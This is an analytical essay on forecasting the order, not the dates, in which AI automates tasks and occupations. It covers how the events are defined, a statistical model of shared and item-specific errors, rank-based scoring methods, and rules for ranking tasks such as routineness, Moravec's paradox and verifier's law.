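# Forecasting the order in which AI automates work, rather than the dates

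## What a forecast of order claims, and why it might be more reliable than a date

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and work give a year. A forecast of order gives only the sequence in which AI will automate different kinds of work. A forecast that puts bookkeeping before plumbing is right if bookkeeping is automated first, whether that happens in 2027 or 2060. The items in the sequence can be tasks, occupations, sectors or places. Leaving out the year is attractive because people who study the question disagree about years by decades, but may disagree much less about the order.

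Economists have made forecasts of this kind for some time, usually under other names. The research group Epoch AI reviewed methods for predicting automation and sorted them into three kinds: rating the features of tasks, matching task descriptions against the text of patents, and surveying experts. Only the surveys produce years. The other two methods score each task or occupation, and a higher score means only that the work is more open to AI than lower-scoring work.

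The basic unit in this literature is the task, which the economist David Autor defines as "a unit of work activity that produces output," such as moving an object or performing a calculation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Much of the research starts from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and abilities.

Automation here means AI doing a task in place of a person. Many published scores, as Epoch AI complains, mix this with cases where AI speeds up a worker who still does the task or lowers the skill the task demands. For example, an AI assistant for customer support agents raised their productivity by 14%, almost entirely by bringing weaker agents up to the level of the best. The agents still did the work, so this was not automation, but it would raise the occupation's score on many of the scales in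 use.

### Four events, and four possible orders

"AI will reach this work before that work" is still ambiguous, because at least four different events could count as reaching it:

- AI can do the task to the required standard, whatever it costs. The task is then feasible.
- AI pays: using it costs less than using a person, once the bill includes checking, errors and insurance.
- People or firms actually use AI for the task at work. This is adoption.
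- Employment in the occupation falls.

The standard economic model of automation links feasibility to adoption through cost. In that model, as *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a firm assigns each task to labor or machines, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves or gets cheaper, firms give more tasks to machines, but employment doesn't necessarily fall. If the product becomes cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the firm may want more people for the remaining tasks.

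Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets scans, shows how far apart the events can be. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and he looked right about feasibility. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Even here, feasibility depends heavily on the "required standard", since the accuracy of such tools can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

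Whether AI pays in radiology is a separate question. US regulators hold software that reads scans without a doctor to a much higher standard, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover its diagnoses. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports a vendor's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging tools spread widely. The tools also need costly supervision, and as of May 2026 they were not yet reducing radiologists' workloads or hospitals' costs, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

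Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Employment has moved in the opposite direction from Hinton's advice, with US residency programs offering a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay that year was $520,000 according to Mousa and $571,000 according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Part of the explanation is that radiologists do other work besides reading scans. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though the share must be higher for those who now read scans remotely all day.

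Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017, at about the time of CheXNet, so automating online translation and radiology became feasible at nearly the same time. But demand for human labor in the two fields diverged. In a study that Epoch AI reviews, the value of translation jobs on an online marketplace fell by about 30% in the affected language pairs relative to the others. Radiologists were still in short supply nearly a decade after CheXNet. A forecaster who ranked the two occupations by feasibility should therefore have given a different answer from one who ranked them by falling demand, and both could have been right.

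The events don't have to follow the order of the list above. Mousa describes an older generation of software for reading mammograms that was profitable to use, and that clinics adopted, before it could do the job. The US regulator approved it in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening for its use in 2001. By 2010 it was reading about 74% of the country's mammograms alongside a clinician. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, the clinics that used such software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

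### How far apart the dates are

Forecasts of dates are ambiguous in the same way, and current ones differ widely. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter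 after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a much earlier date for a less demanding milestone. He sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he uses the term for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

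Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2050, but probably not all of it. Legg expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind, in the early or middle 2030s. Full AGI requires at least as much ability as the panel's definition, which the panel's experts gave only a 25% chance of being met by 2039. The podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) has a similar spread between two people who agree on much else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

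The wording of a question can shift the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation requires deployment as well as ability, which explains some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

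### Why the order could survive a wrong date

The statistical case for forecasting order starts from a guess that errors in dates largely share the same causes. The supply of chips, the money for training, and whether current methods keep working all help decide when AI will reach many kinds of work. If investment falls sharply, AI will reach all of them later. A forecaster who didn't foresee that would get every date wrong in the same direction but might still get the order right.

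To make this precise, let T be the waiting time until AI reaches an item, and split its logarithm into three parts:

log T = C + d + e

C is the pace common to every item on the list. The term d is the forecaster's estimate of the item's difficulty. The term e is everything the forecaster gets wrong about that particular item, such as by missing an unexpected law or a lucky breakthrough, or by misjudging how hard the work is. The logarithm is there because a change of pace multiplies waiting times. If progress runs at half speed, a three-year wait becomes six years and a ten-year wait becomes twenty, and both move by the same amount on a log scale.

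Now compare two items, A and B, where the forecaster thinks that B is harder:

log T(B) − log T(A) = [d(B) − d(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

C has dropped out. The forecaster can be as ignorant as you like about the overall pace of AI, and the comparison doesn't suffer. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent of one another, the chance that A really does come first is

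Φ( gap in difficulty ÷ (√2 × s) )

where s is the standard deviation of each item's own error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because two errors enter the comparison, one for each item.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose C has a standard deviation of 0.8, so an ordinary surprise about the pace multiplies or divides every waiting time by about 2.2. Suppose also that each item's own error has a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of 1.35, and that the gap in difficulty is 0.6, so B should take about 1.8 times as long as A. Then 0.6 ÷ (√2 × 0.3) is 1.41, and the forecaster has the right order with probability 0.92.

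The dates are much less certain than the order because both kinds of error affect them. The combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of about 3. If the median wait is six years for A and eleven for B, the interval for A runs from two years to 18, and the interval for B runs from a little under four years to about 33. Although the two intervals overlap heavily, the probability that A comes before B is still 92%.

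Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on. All of these figures are invented too.

| What changes | Sd of common pace | Sd of each item's own error | Gap in difficulty | Chance of the right order | 80% interval for a date, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | factor of 3 |
| Pace twice as uncertain | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | factor of 8 |
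| Items less predictable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | factor of 4.3 |
| Items nearly equal in difficulty | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.59 | factor of 3 |

Doubling the uncertainty about the pace makes the dates much less reliable but doesn't affect the order. But once the error specific to each item is as large as the error in the pace, the order is right only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the argument holds if the errors are mostly shared, the gaps in difficulty are large, and the items do not all arrive together. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question about AI and the particular list.

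### Are the errors mostly shared?

There is decent evidence that forecasts of what AI can do tend to miss in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most of the misses underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also predicted 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, and AI passed 50% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. The scenario *AI 2027* erred the other way, with events running at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. That is roughly what we would expect if the events shared a common pace and the forecast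 set it a little too high.

Forecasters also revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked individual forecasters and found that their dates generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers many people's forecasts of a single item, AGI, while the argument depends on forecasts of many items sharing an error. The forecasters also read one another, so their revisions may not be independent.

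Mathematics is the awkward case for a forecast of order. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, and Todd reports that their median was about 2054. In November 2026 AI helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, and the actual wait was at most 23 months, shorter by a factor of about 15. If a faster common pace accounts for a factor of three, mathematics still arrived about five times sooner than its place in the order implied, and an error that large moves an item ahead of many others. With the invented figure of 0.3 for an item's own error, this would be a surprise of more than five standard deviations,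 so 0.3 is far too small for some items.

The forecasts that Todd scored were most accurate on employment and economic growth. Most forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and there has been none. A forecaster can therefore expect AI's abilities to arrive years too late and still be right about jobs, which suggests that the common pace applies to feasibility and that later events have their own timing. Radiology fits this pattern, since the delays there came from insurers, regulators and the other work radiologists do. These hurdles differ between occupations, so they go into e and not into C. An order of feasibility should therefore be easier to forecast than an order of job losses.

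The same applies to lists that mix very different kinds of work. If robots and language models improve at different speeds, an office task and a warehouse task don't share a single C, so comparing them cancels less of the error.

### Large gaps, and items that arrive together

The size of the gaps depends a good deal on how finely the forecaster divides the list. Suppose a list has ten evenly spaced items, and the hardest is expected to take six times as long as the easiest. With the starting numbers above, a forecaster would almost never confuse the two ends of the list. But neighboring items are only 0.2 apart, so the forecaster would order a given pair of neighbors correctly about 68% of the time. A claim that one group of tasks will come well before another can therefore be reliable even when the detailed order in a ranking from 1 to 10 is mostly noise.

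The remaining worry is that AI might reach everything on the list at nearly the same time. VentureBeat reports that, within ten days, AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory, and a stream of smaller results. Anyone who had carefully ranked those problems by difficulty would have gained only a few days' notice. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects something similar on a much larger scale. In Patel's scenario, AI soon does AI research as well as the best people do, which fits so much progress into a single year that AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

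In the model above, a faster pace alone shortens the gaps between items but keeps their order, so knowing the order becomes less useful. With waits of six years for A and eleven for B, the gap is five years. If everything runs six times faster, it shrinks to ten months. The order is lost only if a single new system brings many items at once, and the extent to which AI improves at all tasks together is an empirical question.

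Even in Patel's scenario, the items would bunch together on feasibility first. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that's right, adoption and employment effects could still be spread over a long period, one item after another, even once the items all become feasible at about the same time. By the reasoning above, that order would be harder to forecast than the order of feasibility.

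### A smaller claim

Even if all three conditions hold and forecasts of order are right more often than forecasts of dates, that doesn't mean order is the better thing to forecast. Much of the extra reliability comes from grading the same knowledge on an easier question. Anyone who gives a date for every item has also given an order, so a set of dates claims everything an order does and more. The date forecaster in the worked example, wrong by a factor of three, would have the same 92% chance of putting A and B in the right order.

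A forecast of order is informative only to the extent that sensible people might have expected a different order. The forecast that minimal AGI will not arrive after full AGI is perfectly reliable, because anything that counts as full AGI also counts as minimal AGI, but nobody learns anything from it.

A forecast of order also has to bear on the decision at hand. Suppose a medical student heard in 2016 that AI would reach radiology before the rest of medicine. That forecast has held up well, since radiology accounts for roughly three-quarters of the medical AI devices that US regulators have cleared, by Mousa's count. But the student needed to know whether radiologists would still have work ten years later. They did, and in November 2026 *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) described them as still in demand. A student who avoided radiology because of the forecast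 would have turned down one of the best-paid specialties in the US.

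## Choosing the list, the event and the score

Before anyone can check a forecast of order, the forecaster has to decide what is on the list, what counts as AI automating an item, and how to score the forecast against the outcome. A bad choice can make a worthless forecast look good.

### What goes on the list

Coarse items, such as occupations and sectors, have better data than individual tasks. Statistical agencies publish figures on occupations and sectors, but there is little data on AI use for most of the nearly 19,000 occupation-task pairs in O*NET.

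Coarse items, such as whole occupations, can hide large differences between tasks. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which analyzes 750 million Chinese job ads, gives each task an exposure score for how much of the work AI could do or speed up, then scores each occupation by the weighted average of its tasks. An occupation whose tasks all score 0.5 ties with one where half the tasks score 1 and the other half score 0, though AI may affect the two quite differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms want less labor in an occupation as the average exposure of its tasks rises, but that workers can offset some of the loss if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, by moving their effort to the others. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) adds that occupations with the same average can face different effects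 when their tasks form a chain or one of them is a bottleneck.

Estimates of how much employment is at risk can also depend on whether a study assesses occupations or tasks. Epoch AI contrasts Frey and Osborne, who assessed whole occupations and put about 50% of US employment at high risk of automation, with Arntz and colleagues, who assessed tasks and put the figure at 9% across OECD countries.

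A list of 20 items contains 190 pairs, but these provide far fewer than 190 independent tests of the forecaster if the items depend on one another. The same model will probably make translating contracts and translating manuals feasible on the same day, so correctly placing both before plumbing shows little more skill than correctly placing one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar dependence in the public evidence on AI progress. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from one measurement program run by the evaluator METR, and Costa warns against treating them as 52 independent replications.

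The easiest way to get a high score is to pad the list with comparisons that nobody would get wrong. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, report a case where this happened by accident. They tested whether a 2023 exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues ranks the tasks that people do with Anthropic's Claude above the tasks they don't. It ordered 77% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. But the usage data could count a task as used only if the 2023 score had already rated it as exposed, so the score couldn't get a pair wrong if it contained a used task and an unexposed one. By the paper's figures, such pairs make up 49% of the total. On the remaining pairs the score was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

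### What counts as reaching an item

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of an ambiguous question. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these can come months apart. "Automatable" is even more ambiguous. In a survey that Epoch AI reviews, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at machine learning conferences in 2018 what share of tasks would be automatable in ten years, without defining the word. The answers ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of that range must reflect real disagreement about AI, but nobody can tell how much comes from different readings of the word.

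A good check is the clairvoyance test, which a forecast passes if someone who sees the future could say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credits the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "AI will automate bookkeeping before paralegal work" fails the test, but it would pass if it named a survey, the exact tasks, and a threshold, such as half of firms using AI for the task with no person checking each output.

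The choice of threshold can determine the order by itself. By 2010, American mammography had passed a threshold of "used in half of cases" with the older software that Mousa describes. But that software worked alongside a clinician, so a threshold of "no human review" would have put mammography behind many tasks that far fewer firms had handed to machines. Exposure scores have the same problem. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) require a saving of only 25% in *Nine Raters, One Index*, and call their threshold "necessarily arbitrary".

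Some thresholds have no right answer. AI could speed up many tasks only after someone builds software to connect it to a firm's systems, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit these tasks should get today. Under the 2023 score, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 if these tasks get no credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. The choice also affects how occupations are ranked. The rank correlation between the new index and the 2023 score was 0.92 when these tasks got half credit and 0.54 when they got none (1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders). A forecaster who chose the credit after seeing the outcome could make a mediocre forecast look much better, so the threshold has to be public before the forecast is. For the same reason, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it has opened.

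Scores also depend on who judges. Henseke and colleagues gave nine AI models the same instructions and asked them to rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. But the models' rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. This is decent evidence that changing the judge affects the order less than the levels, though all nine models could share a bias that their agreement would hide. Human judges also disagreed substantially in *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), where four people independently rated 200 tasks by how much of the work is producing a first draft. Disputes over whether milestones had been met also complicate the scoring of a 2016 survey of AI researchers. At a minimum, the judge should be someone other than the forecaster.

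The test used to score a forecast can change while the forecast is running. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, revised its test, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions. A doubling in task length on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so "the first model to reach eight hours" can mean different things before and after the revision. The forecast should name the version and a fallback in case the source disappears.

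The forecast also needs an end date and a rule for items that AI hasn't reached by then. These should count as later than everything AI did reach, because if they were dropped, a forecaster who ranked one of them first would go unpenalized for the worst mistake on the list. If a task dies out before AI reaches it, it counts as later than whatever AI had reached by that time.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a trade-off between rigor of this kind and relevance, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. A forecast about falling employment is more relevant to most workers than one about feasibility, but it will take longer to resolve, so a sensible list includes both.

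### Four ways to state an order

The simplest forecast is a full ranking from first to last, but it doesn't show which pairs are in a nearly certain order and which are a coin flip. A partial ranking allows ties where the forecaster has no view. Sorting items into early, middle and late groups gives a partial ranking with a few large ties, which suits a forecaster who can tell distant items apart but not neighbors.

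The most informative of the usual forms is a probability for each pair, such as 0.55 that AI reaches invoices before emails and 0.98 that it reaches invoices before plumbing. One can usually turn these probabilities into a ranking or groups, but not the other way round. They also allow a fairer score. If a tie earns half a point and a correct guess earns one, a forecaster who is only 51% sure can expect more points from guessing than from declaring a tie. The Brier score removes that incentive. It is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. When the forecast order turns out wrong, a probability of 0.55 scores 0.30 and a probability of 0.98 scores 0.96, while a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

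Pairwise probabilities can contradict one another, however. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to A before B and 0.9 to B before C. A can fail to come before C only if at least one of those two comparisons also fails, and each has a 10% chance of failing. So the probability of A before C must be at least 0.8. The general rule is

P(A before B) + P(B before C) − P(A before C) ≤ 1

for every three items. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, this rule is a complete test of consistency for up to five items, provided that no probability is negative and the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. For longer lists more conditions apply, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes doubts that anyone will find a manageable set that works for every length.

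The forecaster can draw waiting times for all the items from a model such as log T = C + d + e, instead of filling in the probabilities by hand. Repeating this thousands of times and counting how often each item comes before each other one gives the probabilities. Every draw is a possible order, so the counts can't contradict one another. If the items' own errors are independent and equally large, the results also meet a stricter condition defined in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022): if A probably comes before B, and B before C, then the probability that A comes before C is at least as high as the higher of those two probabilities. A valid set of probabilities can break this condition, but a forecaster should have a reason for breaking it.

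Multiplying the probabilities of a ranking's pairs doesn't give the probability of the whole ranking, as *Top-$k$ Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) shows. With three items and 0.5 for every pair, the product gives each of the six orders a probability of 1/8, which adds up to only 0.75. The other 0.25 is assigned to impossible cycles, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) also notes that the pairs don't in general determine the probabilities of the full orders. Every pair is at 0.5 if all six orders are equally likely, but also if A-B-C and C-B-A are equally likely and no other order is possible. B comes first a third of the time in the first case and never in the second.

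### Scoring five items by hand

Suppose a forecaster ranks five tasks at the start of 2027, and the event is that half of the firms doing the task use AI for it without checking each output. The end date is 2035, and all the numbers are invented.

| Task | Forecast rank | Year reached | Actual rank | Difference in rank, squared | Firms using AI for it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating manuals | 1 | 2028 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
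| Answering customer emails | 2 | 2031 | 4 | 4 | 15% |
| Matching invoices to orders | 3 | 2027 | 1 | 4 | 22% |
| Picking goods in a warehouse | 4 | 2030 | 3 | 1 | 6% |
| Cleaning hotel rooms | 5 | not by 2035 | 5 | 0 | 1% |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences in rank. With n items and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. Because the differences are squared, one large misplacement lowers ρ more than several small ones.

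Kendall's rank correlation compares items in pairs. Five items make ten pairs, and the forecast puts three of them in the wrong order: manuals before invoices, emails before invoices, and emails before warehouse picking. Kendall's τ is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Concordance is the share of pairs in the right order, with ties in the forecast counting half. Here it is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. Without ties, concordance equals (τ + 1) ÷ 2, so it carries the same information as τ but is easier to read.

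Hotel cleaning must come last because it is the only item AI hasn't reached. If there were two such items, their order would be unknown. The forecaster would give both rank 4.5 when calculating the correlations and leave their pair out of the concordance. The forecaster can use the same rule to score the forecast early. At the end of 2029, AI has reached only invoices and manuals, so seven pairs have a known order. The forecast has five of them right, a concordance of 0.71.

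Scores computed early, when many tasks have not yet been automated, may be too high. In *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards*, Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson (2026) apply concordance to survival after a stroke. Patients still alive at the end of the study correspond to tasks not yet automated, such as hotel cleaning. The researchers warn that the standard version of concordance is biased upward when there is a large share of such cases, and they also use a version that reweights the pairs to correct for this.

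### Better than a simple rule

A concordance of 0.7 means little without a baseline. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and often higher when the list is this short. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 29 get at least seven of the ten pairs right, so a random order would do at least as well as this forecaster 24% of the time.

A tougher baseline is the rule "screen work before physical work", which puts manuals, emails and invoices in one group, ahead of warehouse picking and hotel cleaning. The rule decides six of the ten pairs and gets five right, missing only emails against picking. The other four pairs are ties worth half a point each, so the rule scores 7 out of 10, the same as the forecaster. The forecaster got two of those four pairs right, so the detailed ranking added nothing beyond the rule. Including hotel cleaning also inflated the forecaster's score, because all four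 of its pairs came out right. Without it, the forecaster's concordance falls to 0.5.

Ranking the tasks by the share of firms already using AI in 2026 does better than either. It gets nine pairs out of ten right, because AI use was already further along on invoices. A forecaster who scores 0.7 has therefore done worse than someone with no opinion about AI who copied that order from a survey.

Last year's adoption is a weak guide, though, for tasks where hardly anyone has started using AI. In the data that Mouchel and colleagues used, only 7.6% of tasks counted as having any AI use. A ranking by past use leaves the other 92% tied, so a forecaster who can order those tasks even slightly better than chance adds information that the adoption figures lack.

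## Ranking tasks by technical difficulty

To order tasks that hardly anyone has handed to AI yet, a forecaster needs a rule for which kinds of work are technically easier. Researchers have proposed several, each based on something observable in advance: whether the task follows fixed steps, how long ago humans evolved the skill, how easily someone can check the result, how long the task takes, or how much training data exists. These rules rank tasks only by technical feasibility.

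### Routine work before non-routine work

Economists' standard rule comes from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks. A conventional program does only what a programmer has spelled out, so it can take over a task only if someone can write down the steps. That is possible for record-keeping and repetitive assembly, but not for legal writing, medical diagnosis or truck driving, because the people who do that work can't fully explain how they do it. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to make professionals more productive at analytical work and to make little difference to drivers and janitors.

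This was a good forecast for conventional software. Clerical and production jobs tend to be middle-skill, and Schaal (2025) recounts in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that over the following decades demand grew for high-skill and low-skill jobs while middle-skill jobs declined.

The rule did much worse once AI began to learn from examples. Nobody can write down the steps for turning a rough idea into a readable memo, but language models learned to do it before robots could clean hotel rooms. The 2003 scheme classes both tasks as non-routine, so it gives no reason to expect AI to replace people in one before the other.

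### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, because the senses and muscles had evolved over a billion years and abstract thought over a very short time. Erdil turned the idea into a rule for forecasting in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024).

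Erdil's argument starts with the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing their strengths would take about 100 terabytes. The genome holds less than one gigabyte, so it can specify the brain's design and the way it learns, but not what an adult brain knows. Natural selection improved that design for skills that are both old and vital to survival, such as seeing and moving, so the brain still has better algorithms for them than AI does. It has no such advantage in algebra, where AI can make up the difference with more data and computing power.

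Nobody can measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Long selection for a skill leaves little variation in it. Nearly everyone walks well, but one mathematician may easily produce ten times as much as another. A wide gap therefore suggests that a skill will be automated early, though Erdil treats it as one signal among several.

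In December 2024 Erdil listed tasks he expected AI to automate early and tasks he expected it to automate late. The early group was abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images) and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. The late group was work that demands dexterity, such as plumbing, car repair and surgery. It did not include teachers and pharmacists, because they need little dexterity even though they work in person.

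Mathematics is the clearest success for Erdil's order. In the month his essay appeared, the AI researchers surveyed gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of the company's models disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Erdil gave no date, but anyone using his order would have been less surprised than the researchers were.

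Scientific research is a partial success. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 AI agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue. Management is hard to score because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them.

The best measurements for the late group concern driving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the pace of progress in several fields and found it slower in driving than in competition mathematics, as Erdil would have expected. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its performance, while AI took about three months to double the length of the competition mathematics problems it could solve.

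### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. AI researchers have instead relied on the tasks they find interesting. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts, because they make no progress on them. That leaves tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, like soccer, or the reverse, like searching the web. Among these remaining tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI will be negatively related because of how the tasks were selected. Narayanan concludes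 that the paradox describes what researchers choose to work on and can't predict which problems will turn out to be easy.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked only in closed worlds with fully specified rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox themselves count as hard for AI. Human reasoning may depend on the older parts of the mind, in which case it isn't a separate and easier skill. Narayanan thinks the paradox has done harm by encouraging people to expect superhuman AI scientists and executives soon and by reassuring them that capable robots are far off.

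Computer vision is Narayanan's best example. Researchers used to cite it as a hard problem that illustrated the paradox. Around 2012, they began training deep neural networks on graphics chips, and AI became much better at recognizing objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind this advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book.

Erdil's version is also badly wrong here. Sight is among the oldest and most vital skills, but AI learned to recognize objects about a decade before it could hold a fluent conversation and about 14 years before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Erdil can answer that his rule also considers data, and that images were plentiful. But a rule with two factors and no fixed weights can explain almost any order afterward.

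The mathematical results of 2026 support Erdil, who predicted them, but they don't refute Narayanan. Proofs have fixed rules, so a forecaster who expected AI to master closed domains before open ones would also have put mathematics early. Progress in robotics doesn't yet show which of them is right. AI has so far advanced further in software engineering than in plumbing, as Erdil expected, but Narayanan warns that robotics could have a sudden breakthrough at any time, as image recognition did in 2012.

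The complaint about biased samples applies less to a list of jobs such as O\*NET, which includes tasks because employers pay for them, whether or not AI researchers find them interesting. One could run Narayanan's test by rating how much human performance varies on each O\*NET task and comparing the ratings with AI's measured success. Schaal has made such ratings, and researchers at MIT have measured AI's success on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks, so most of the data already exists.

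### Work that is easy to check

Narayanan suggests in passing that reasoning might be limited by a lack of verifiers. AI can play millions of games of chess and learn at once which it won, but it has no such way to learn which of millions of legal arguments were good. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* had already proposed a general rule in 2025, "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

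The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and the score can rank good answers above acceptable ones. Sudoku meets these conditions well, but a new scientific hypothesis doesn't, since it takes a minute to propose and may take years to test.

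In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasted conventional software, which automates what people can specify, with AI, which automates what they can verify. This explains why routineness stopped being a good guide to which tasks can be automated. A programmer who can't write down how to fix a bug can still write a test that shows whether the bug is gone.

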